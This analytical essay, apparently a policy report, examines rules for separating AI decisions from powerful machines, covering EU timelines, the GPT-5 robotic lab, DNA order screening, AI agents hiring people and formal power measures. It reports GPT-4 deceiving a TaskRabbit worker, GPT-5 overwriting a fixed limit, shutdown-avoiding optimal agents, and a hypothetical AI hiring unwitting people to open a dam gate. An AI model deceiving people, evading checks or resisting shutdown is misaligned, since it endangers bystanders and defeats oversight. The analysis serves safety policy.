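The European Commission is less consistent about human involvement. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so adding a person doesn't by itself take the system out of the high-risk class. Yet one example excludes software that warns of power cuts, partly because it only gives control-room operators more options. Another covers an AI system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances under a worker's supervision.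 The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead people and affect the grid's stability, but excludes the system because its link to any harm is indirect.

Limiting the rule to AI that directly controls machines keeps it from covering every spreadsheet in a power company. But it also excludes an AI forecast that leads to a flooded campsite because a tired dam operator believed it.

None of the infrastructure requirements applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The main dates are now:

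- 2 December 2027: the rules start for high-risk AI in infrastructure, originally due on 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: they start for high-risk AI in regulated products.
- 2 August 2030: public authorities' older infrastructure systems must comply.

Other infrastructure systems already in use by December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Plants often keep control equipment for decades, so this exemption could last a long time.

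### Fixed limits or human approval

A plant can keep an AI controller from causing an accident by having a person approve its actions or by having independent hardware block the dangerous ones. Only human approval is separation in the strict sense. However, people authorise the limits that the hardware enforces, and they can do so during the day, with colleagues and drawings to consult.

Hardware has a better record than human operators where the danger is simple to measure. It acts in a fraction of a second, whereas operators can tire or come to trust the controller after a thousand good decisions. In the petrol tank calculation, the operator who answers the alarm cuts the risk by a factor of ten, while a single level 2 shut-off cuts it by a factor of more than a hundred. A second shut-off can reduce the risk further, but as with the two Patriot batteries, it helps much less if a shared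 cause, such as a batch of bad sensors, can make both fail.

A fixed limit protects only against the dangers its designers anticipated. The operator at the dam can telephone the campsite and learn that a school party arrived this afternoon, which a level switch can't detect. Hardware also needs a safe state to fall back on. Closing the inlet valve makes the petrol tank safe, but closing the dam's gates in a flood may destroy the dam, and cutting the power to a city may kill people in its hospitals. Where both action and inaction are dangerous, somebody has to weigh the risks, because a switch can't.

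The two methods work best on different decisions. An AI system can adjust a valve freely within a range that the hazard analysis has found harmless, as long as hardware it can't reprogram enforces the range. A person should approve anything beyond the range and any change to it. There would be few such requests, so the person would have time to check each one instead of approving hundreds a day by reflex.

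At the dam, a separate controller might let the model raise each gate by up to ten centimetres an hour. A stuck gauge could waste some water but couldn't send a wave through the campsite. In a real flood, the operator would turn a key to let the model raise the gates faster. Engineers would have to set the limit for that particular river and check it again whenever someone pitched tents closer to the water. Applying a consequence rule takes much more work than weighing a drone, and the rule is reliable only if the hazard analysis is sound and up to date.

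## AI that acts through laboratories and hired people

A cut-off valve or a data diode keeps an AI system away from one machine, but the system may still be able to send emails and spend money, which is enough to order materials, book time in a laboratory or pay somebody to turn a valve by hand. If such indirect routes are easy, guarding individual machines achieves much less than it seems to.

### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

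In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, published the results of six months in which the model GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. In this method a laboratory breaks open bacteria and mixes their contents, called lysate, with various chemicals and with DNA that encodes the protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four stages:

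1. GPT-5 proposes recipes for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 recipes, with four wells for each, alongside control samples.
2. Software checks the design against a schema, a set of rules about which ingredients are available, how much of each a well may receive and where the controls go.
3. Ginkgo's software converts the designs into instructions for robots, which dispense the liquids, keep the plate warm for about 20 hours and measure how brightly the protein glows.
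4. The measurements go back to GPT-5, which analyses them and designs the next batch.

The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over six rounds, and about 36,000 on more than 580 plates over the whole project. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested. They also improved the lysate and the DNA just before the fourth round, when GPT-5 first received internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but so much had changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due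 to GPT-5. The chemicals it varied account for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram. The rest came from higher yields and from using less lysate and DNA, and the protocol fixed the amounts of both. Even the $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, which the team tested by hand.

Like Google's cooling system, GPT-5 worked freely within limits that people set. They defined the range of experiments the robots could run but didn't have to approve each recipe. The limits mostly held, and Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one case, GPT-5 had overwritten the fixed volume of a compulsory ingredient to make room for others, which left too much liquid in the wells. The team then tightened the schema. The mistake was harmless, but it shows why plant engineers prefer limits that the controller can't edit.

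An energy or force limit would have been useless here. Each reaction was 20 microlitres, and lifting that much liquid by ten centimetres takes about 20 millionths of a joule. All the reactions together would fill a three-litre jug. The danger of such a laboratory depends on what it makes, and in these experiments people had chosen the product. GPT-5 could change the recipe but not the DNA, so every well that worked produced the same harmless fluorescent protein. This restriction was probably the most important safeguard in the project, although it was also just how the team had set up the problem.

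OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that a model able to improve laboratory methods may have implications for biosecurity, which the company assesses under its own safety policy. It also notes that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, six appeared in a standard laboratory test, while a more sensitive method detected nine.

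### Screening DNA orders

If a rule targets the product, it can require checks on the instructions for making it. Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that manufacture it to order. The customer sends a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and the company's software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern" associated with dangerous organisms or toxins. If the software finds a match, someone investigates the order and the customer. Because the software checks the content of the order, it works the same way whether a student, a criminal or an AI system typed the sequence. *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, calls controls on DNA synthesis and on exports the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but argues that governments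 lack the capacity to enforce them as the technical barriers fall.

Screening needs a minimum length because very short sequences carry little information. DNA has four letters, so a particular run of ten turns up by chance about once in every million positions (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and a rule that flagged such runs would flag almost everything. Laboratories also order huge numbers of pieces about 20 letters long for routine tests. But a high minimum would let more dangerous material through in pieces. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article, supported lowering the American minimum from 200 nucleotides to 50. The US health department had already recommended 50 in voluntary guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acids* describes.

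The White House adopted a screening threshold of 50 nucleotides in a policy it issued on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST, the American standards institute, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that violates it can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

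The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. This is close to separation, but software usually authorises the jobs and people handle the doubtful cases.

Britain's guidance, the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, is not binding. It also sets its threshold at 50 nucleotides, and it addresses everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country, however they pay for it. The American policy is therefore stricter but narrower. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that Britain planned to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis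 screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

The largest gap in the American policy is that a privately funded laboratory may still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap, and NTI wants them to cover every supplier. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other complaints by biosecurity experts from the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule for benchtop machines doesn't reach the many machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

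AI could also weaken screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on the list. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs on fragments of proteins that AI had reformulated this way. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two did better after being upgraded. These results are reassuring about known proteins, but a list can't contain a sequence that nobody yet knows is harmful, and Horvitz urges researchers to develop other methods.

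### Hiring people by software

Ginkgo's robots still needed someone to load them, and an AI system without human help could try to hire someone to do it. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents can search the listings, book someone or post a paid task. Suggested tasks typically include collecting a parcel, photographing a building or attending a meeting.

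The site claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups within weeks, but these were people who wanted work, and a reliable count of completed jobs is much harder to find. A Wired reporter who offered his services that month earned nothing and found that many of the tasks were publicity for AI companies. There was evidently little demand from AI agents acting on their own plans rather than carrying out tasks for a marketing department.

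An AI system could hire people without a special website, because couriers, locksmiths and odd-job services take online bookings from anyone who can pay. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described an earlier test in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block software. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker accepted this false explanation. A researcher was operating the website on the model's behalf, so the test didn't show that GPT-4 could have done this alone.

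### Checks and actuators

Suppose the model at the dam can't operate the gates but has an email account and some money. It advertises for someone to go to a service hut at four in the morning and turn a handwheel twelve times. It describes the job as maintenance. A student accepts and turns the wheel, which opens a gate above the campsite.

The student functioned as one more actuator between the AI and the gate, because the student knew nothing about the river or the tents. The arrangement still met the letter of the rule requiring a human in the loop, since the gate couldn't have moved without the student's agreement. The duty operator is a check because the operator knows what opening the gate will do and can refuse.

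Sienicki and Sienicki add competence to the time, information and power to refuse that a Patriot operator needs. The student had plenty of time and could have turned the job down, but had no information that gave them a reason to. Rules for separation therefore have to require that the person who authorises an action understands its purpose, and preferably that this person doesn't depend on the AI for their pay.

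Human criminals have long used other people to carry out physical acts for them. In February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against one and accepted the other's guilty plea to a lesser offence. If their account is true, neither woman knew enough to act as a check on the killing, although each could have refused to take part in a prank.

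The problem resembles Esvelt's worry about DNA. A supplier asked for one short piece of a sequence may see nothing wrong with it, and a courier carrying one of five parcels may not either. Someone who saw all the pieces together might recognise the plan, so the company that runs a hiring service is better placed to act as a check than any of the workers.

### "AI has no body"

All this supports a strong objection to separation. A sufficiently capable AI could get whatever it needed by persuading or paying people, so guarding machines would only change the way it did so. Heads of government command armies and company directors build factories through other people, and an AI could do the same. It might not even need to hire anyone, since it could persuade someone who already has access to the machines. This extends the worry about oracle AI, which could persuade people, to an AI that can also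 pay them.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a body is only one channel of influence for an AI, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They are replying to people who think AI can't be very dangerous because it "has no body". Robots give an AI more options, but it can have serious physical effects without them.

Their evidence for this is modest. They cite two 2023 studies, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models chose actions and called other software, and they accept that such results don't establish unrestricted autonomy or reliable control of critical infrastructure. The Ginkgo project is newer and better evidence, because GPT-5 produced physical results through a laboratory where it controlled no equipment directly. But Ginkgo wanted those results, and its staff knew the purpose, corrected problems and filled the model's requests.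 The project is therefore little evidence of what an AI could achieve against people's wishes, or by hiding its purpose from them.

There seems to be no public case of an AI system hiring a group of people on its own initiative to carry out a serious physical attack. This is only weak evidence of safety, because AI agents have had easy ways to hire people for less than a year and their abilities are improving quickly. The killing in Kuala Lumpur is stronger evidence that the method can work, though its planners could meet and rehearse with their recruits in person.

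### Slower, costlier and easier to notice

Defenders of separation can concede that indirect routes remain open to an AI and argue that they are slower and less reliable. A corrupted update could turn thousands of robotaxis into weapons at once. Hiring a thousand drivers would take days or weeks, many of them wouldn't turn up, and the delay would give people time to notice that something was wrong.

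The argument that cost would limit an AI's use of hired people is less convincing. A hundred errands at $100 each would cost $10,000, which is little for a system that can earn or steal money online. Getting and keeping an account in a false name may be a greater obstacle than the price.

Visibility matters most, because any recruit might become suspicious and tell the police. If each of 100 recruits has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But an AI that made each job look ordinary might reduce the risk to 0.1% per person, which would give the plan about a 90% chance of staying secret. The reply is therefore much stronger against an AI that needs knowing accomplices than against one that only needs people to carry out tasks without understanding their purpose. It also depends on somebody noticing before the harm occurs. Malaysian police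 arrested the two women within days, but Kim was dead and four North Korean suspects had flown out of the country on the day of the attack. The prospect of arrest deters human organisers to some extent, but it may not deter an AI at all.

Barriers also don't have to be perfect. In the chain of steps that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a barrier helps if it acts before the consequences grow too large for it to contain. DNA screening, for example, can do a lot without being perfect. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that include having more than 80% of suppliers screen their orders and customers, and having 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

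Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order. A supplier picked at random would stop the order 72% of the time. Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of getting the order through at least once, but also a 98% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. Under the new American policy, verified screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues also aim to keep buyers uncertain about this, because a buyer who knew would go straight to a supplier that never screens.

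Hiring services could adopt several of these rules. They could verify who is behind each AI agent, keep records, require a stated purpose for jobs at places such as dams and laboratories, and share information about customers who split work across several services. These rules would suit RentAHuman better than a courier firm, which carries thousands of sealed boxes a day and can't ask what each one is for. Dams and laboratories can more easily protect themselves by keeping all strangers, regardless of who hired them, away from their controls and equipment.

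## Attempts at a general definition of physical power

A single definition of physical power that covered dam gates, drones and hired couriers would save regulators from deciding separately what counts as powerful for each kind of machine. It would also cover machines that nobody has built yet. Lawyers have long defined dangerous objects, and since 2005 researchers have proposed formulas for power itself.

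### Mechanism or effect

American federal law defines a firearm mainly as a weapon that can "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". A laboratory can check this without knowing who owns the gun or why. But the definition depends on a mechanism, so it misses anything that does the same harm another way, such as an air rifle that can kill a deer or a drone that flies into someone's face.

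Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, contrast this approach with the law of armed conflict, which judges a weapon by its effects and by how people use it. Government lawyers reviewing a new weapon consider its foreseeable use as well as its physical composition. The law can therefore treat a virus or computer code as a weapon, though neither expels anything.

Gupta and Reddie think American AI policy has made a similar mistake by judging a model's danger from the computing power used to train it. A 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Yet Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A separation rule that used this threshold would not cover those systems.

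They would instead call an AI system weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause such harm. Their definition also covers systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict or materially help someone do harm. It excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

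Software for driving a truck can already kill a pedestrian without retraining, so the definition, read literally, counts it as weaponised even when it is making an ordinary delivery. Gupta and Reddie would narrow this in practice by testing AI systems on particular high-risk tasks, such as designing toxic molecules, writing working cyberattacks and recognising military targets. But then the list of tasks would mostly determine which systems count as weaponised, and somebody would have to draw it up case by case.

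### When a boot is a deadly weapon

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, deals better with ordinary objects. Its definition of a "deadly weapon" covers every firearm and any other device, instrument, material or substance that, "in the manner it is used or is intended to be used", is known to be capable of causing death or serious injury. American courts applying similar tests have counted cars, boots and attack dogs. Under this definition, a carving knife that a kitchen robot uses to prepare food would become a deadly weapon if the robot lunged at somebody with it.

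A court usually applies this definition after an assault, when it can hear from witnesses. Keeping AI decisions apart from powerful machines requires deciding in advance whether a machine counts as powerful. The words "intended to be used" help with human suspects, who may have shown their intent by making threats or buying a map, but nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI system intends.

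A robot's planned movement is easier to inspect than its intentions. A separate controller that let the robot move the knife only above a chopping board would apply the Code's idea in advance.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its task. Sugar gives a bacterium more places to go and money gives a person more choices, so they decided to measure the options themselves. They treated an agent's actions as a message that travels through the world to the agent's own sensors. Empowerment is the most information that such a message can carry:

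Empowerment = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over p(a)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)], summed over every a and s

- A is the sequence of actions the agent takes over a fixed number of steps, and a is one possible sequence.
- S is what the agent's sensors read at the end, and s is one possible reading.
- p(a) is the probability that the agent picks sequence a.
- p(s|a) is the probability of reading s after sequence a, and p(s) is the overall probability of reading s.
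- I(A; S), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that the reading gives about which sequence the agent chose.
- "max" means using whichever p(a) makes I(A; S) largest.

Suppose an AI system can move a dam's gate to any of four positions in one step, and a sensor reports the result. The maximum comes from choosing each position equally often. Each reading then has an overall probability of 1/4, but a probability of 1 after the matching command, so the system's empowerment is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Adding a second gate with four positions makes 16 combinations and raises empowerment to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If a fault sends the gates to random positions whatever the command, p(s|a) equals p(s), and empowerment is zero.

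The second gate adds 2 bits whether it is ten metres wide or the size of a letterbox. The formula counts only what the agent's own sensors detect, so flooding the campsite adds nothing to the total for a system with no camera downstream. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left out other observers because they were studying how an agent's sensors and limbs might evolve together, but a safety rule has to count the effects on everyone else.

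### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They proved that in many simple environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. Real AI systems rarely act optimally, as they acknowledge, but the result gives some reason to expect a capable system to find machinery useful whatever its goal. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

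POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. Each R represents one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward for the present state.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward that is t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now.
- V(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect under R, starting from s.
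- E is the average over many reward functions, drawn from a probability distribution that the user of the formula chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being where it already is. The fraction at the front rescales the result so that a reward of 1 at every future step gives a POWER of 1.

If the reward for each of the gate's four positions is a random number between 0 and 1, the best policy is to move at once to the position with the highest reward and stay there. POWER is therefore the average of the largest of four random numbers, which is 4/5. With 16 combinations, it is 16/17, or about 0.94. Going from 4 states to 16 doubles empowerment but raises POWER by less than a fifth.

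POWER also depends heavily on the distribution of goals it averages over. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution rewards only a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. A regulator would have to choose the distribution, and the goal of flooding a campsite would carry very little weight in any ordinary one.

### A telephone and a grenade

Someone who can dial any eight-digit number can make 100 million different calls, or about 26.6 bits of empowerment, while someone who can throw a grenade to any of eight places, or keep it, has nine possible outcomes, or about 3.2 bits. POWER is also higher for the telephone if the goals are varied, because more of them require a conversation than an explosion.

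The ranking makes some sense, because a general can do more with a telephone than a soldier can with a grenade, and an AI system needs only a connection to hire people. But it doesn't help decide whether to lock away the telephone or the grenade, because both formulas measure how much an agent can choose, and neither gives special weight to outcomes in which somebody dies.

Adding energy to the formula doesn't solve this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes using empowerment per joule, which measures efficiency. A bulldozer that uses a thousand times as much energy as a toy to offer the same choice of outcomes would get a thousandth of the toy's score, so it would count as less powerful.

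Empowerment can also favour options that are of no use to anyone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give the person one of two sets of controls:

- Seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
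- Controls that let the person reach any of the four goals. Only 13 histories are possible, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the switches, and the person would achieve nothing.

### Measuring what people lose

A measure of danger should depend on what a machine can take away from people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, provide a starting point by measuring a person's power as:

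I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goals the person might have

C is the probability that the person would attain a goal if they pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so it favours reliable options. At the suggested value of 2, a goal the person would attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. A camper who can be sure of attaining any one of 16 goals has 4 bits of power. If a flood cuts the road and leaves only two of those goals attainable, the camper has 1 bit.

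When Heitzig and Potham combine many people's scores, they give extra protection to the people with the lowest scores. At one setting of their formula, no gain to seven other people who each start with one bit can make up for taking away somebody's last bit.

A regulator could define a machine's physical power as the largest loss of this kind that it could cause. A grenade would then rank above a telephone that reaches only strangers and below one that reaches a missile crew, which is a much more sensible order. The definition would also cover harm without injury, such as locking somebody in a room.

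In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss in simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then compared the bystander's influence over future states with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a narrower range for this work, 27% to 56%. The assistant causes the loss by leaving boxes in the way, much as a delivery robot might block a wheelchair ramp. Nobody in the grids is hurt, and no force limit would detect the loss.

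However, an inspector can't get any of these numbers just by examining a machine. Heitzig and Potham's formula needs a model of the world, a list of goals people might have and a prediction of how they would behave. They leave testing to later work, and they warn that a system guided by the formula could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model. They also calculate that a robot guided by it would usually disable a button that destroys the robot, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. That is a strong reason not to let an AI system apply the measure to itself, though a regulator could still use it to compare machines.

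Records of a system in use are easier to obtain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people attain their goal with how often they would do so by chance. With four equally likely goals and one outcome each time, people would succeed 25% of the time by chance. If their actual success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the lower bound on how much outcomes reveal about people's goals would fall from 1.37 bits to 0.21. This comparison could detect a gradual loss of control over an office assistant or a traffic system. It would be of little use for a dam, because the first bad result may be the disaster.

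### No single joule

Even the right quantity would have no natural cutoff. A machine that carries one joule is harmless, and one extra joule never turns a harmless machine into a powerful one. Repeating that step 15 million times leads to the conclusion that a loaded truck at freeway speed is harmless. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and no single removal stops it from being a heap.

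Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some hold that "powerful" has an exact boundary which nobody can know, and others that it can be partly true that a machine is powerful. A regulator can set a threshold without settling this. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is an arbitrary choice from a sensible range, which includes 28 but not 300. Lawmakers set a single number so that drivers know how fast they can go and police know when to stop them, without implying that 29 is safe and 31 is dangerous.

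Manufacturers design products to fall just under such limits. The drone maker DJI, for example, sells models that weigh 249 grams, just below the American and European limit of 250. This matters little, because a 249-gram drone is about as safe as a 240-gram one. A greater worry is that regulators may raise a limit in small steps. If 250 grams is acceptable, a company can ask why 260 is not, and a regulator who grants every small request may end up permitting something it would originally have refused. Requiring new evidence about injuries before each change would slow this down.

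The energy and force limits on drones and robots had a bigger problem than vagueness, because no choice of number would have dealt with explosives or knives.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule, because it fixes in advance what counts as a violation. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. His argument favours a weight limit for small drones, which people fly constantly, and a standard for dams, which differ from one another. Consequence analysis in industrial plants turns a standard into a rule by fixing limits for each site.

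Schuett considers definitions based on what a system can do precise and likely to survive technical change, but both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Definitions based on what people use a system for better exclude harmless cases, but new uses will keep appearing. He also quotes the US Supreme Court, which in 1926 condemned laws so vague that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at their meaning. A law that made it a crime to connect AI to "powerful machines" but did not define the term might well be void for vagueness.

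Rules also suit separation better than standards do, because someone or something has to decide whether an action needs approval before the machine moves. A simple lock can enforce a numerical limit, but it can't judge what is reasonable. Under a standard, a person or a second AI system would have to consider every doubtful action, and somebody would have to check the second system too.

### A thousand machines below the limit

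A limit on each machine does not prevent the use of many together. A thousand 250-gram drones flying at 19 metres per second have a combined kinetic energy of about 45,000 joules, a third of that of one robotaxi in city traffic. But the drones can hit a thousand people in different places, so judging the danger by their combined energy would underestimate it.

Small household machines can be powerful together if their effects add up. An electric water heater draws about three kilowatts, and no sensible rule would call it powerful. But an AI system that controlled 500,000 of them through the manufacturer's app could add 1,500 megawatts to the demand for electricity within seconds. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and it could black out a region. By contrast, 500,000 robot vacuum cleaners can't combine their pushing force, because they are in different houses.

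The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to everything under one controller. Banking law has a similar provision. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up a deposit to avoid the report is also a crime. For AI, "one controller" would be hard to define. If regulators looked only at ownership, a company could avoid the limit by dividing its fleet among subsidiaries. Shared software is a better guide to the danger, because one corrupted update could reach every machine that runs it, but regulators might then have to treat a large part of a country's machines as a single system.

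### Testing the criteria on six machines

The table at the end of this section applies each criterion to six machines under the control of an AI system:

- a kitchen robot with a weak arm, holding a carving knife
- a ten-kilogram delivery drone
- a loaded driverless truck
- an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses
- a 20-tonne dam gate that rises at one centimetre per second
- a swarm of 1,000 unarmed drones, each weighing 200 grams.

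The AI runs on board the robot, the delivery drone, the truck and the pump. It controls the gate and the swarm from a distance.

Definitions based on weapon lists, design purpose or a function test like the one in paragraph 25 miss all six, because nobody made any of them as a weapon. A rule based on location covers the pump but not the dam gate. A 10-bit limit on empowerment has the same result if the pump can choose among 2,000 dose sizes (11 bits), while the gate has only four positions (2 bits). The energy limit also misses the gate, because the moving gate itself carries only about one joule and the water does the damage.

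A consequence rule covering anything that could kill one person would include all six machines, but also a ladder. Raising the threshold to dozens of serious injuries would leave only the truck and the gate, unless the rule counts together all machines under the same control. A measure of lost human power would probably give similar results to the consequence rules but take far more work.

An insulin pump can kill its wearer by delivering an overdose, so there is good reason for a rule on powerful machines to cover it. But covering a machine doesn't settle which safeguard it needs. These pumps adjust the dose every few minutes around the clock, so a wearer who had to approve each change couldn't get a night's sleep. A fixed maximum dose that the AI can't alter would protect the wearer better.

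| Does the criterion cover it? | Kitchen robot with knife | Delivery drone | Truck | Insulin pump | Dam gate | Swarm of small drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named weapon class | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Function: attacks targets with a weapon | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Design purpose: made to injure | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Manner of use (Model Penal Code) | Only in an attack | Only in an attack | Only in an attack | Only in an attack | Only in an attack | Only in an attack |
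| Location: AI runs on the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Energy: over 80 joules per machine | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety record: approval until the record is good | Yes | Until proven | Until proven | Until proven | Yes, floods are too rare | Yes |
| Empowerment: over 10 bits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consequence: one machine could kill someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
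| Consequence: one machine could seriously injure dozens | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reach: all machines under the same control could seriously injure dozens | If in a fleet | If in a fleet | Yes | If in a fleet | Yes | Yes |
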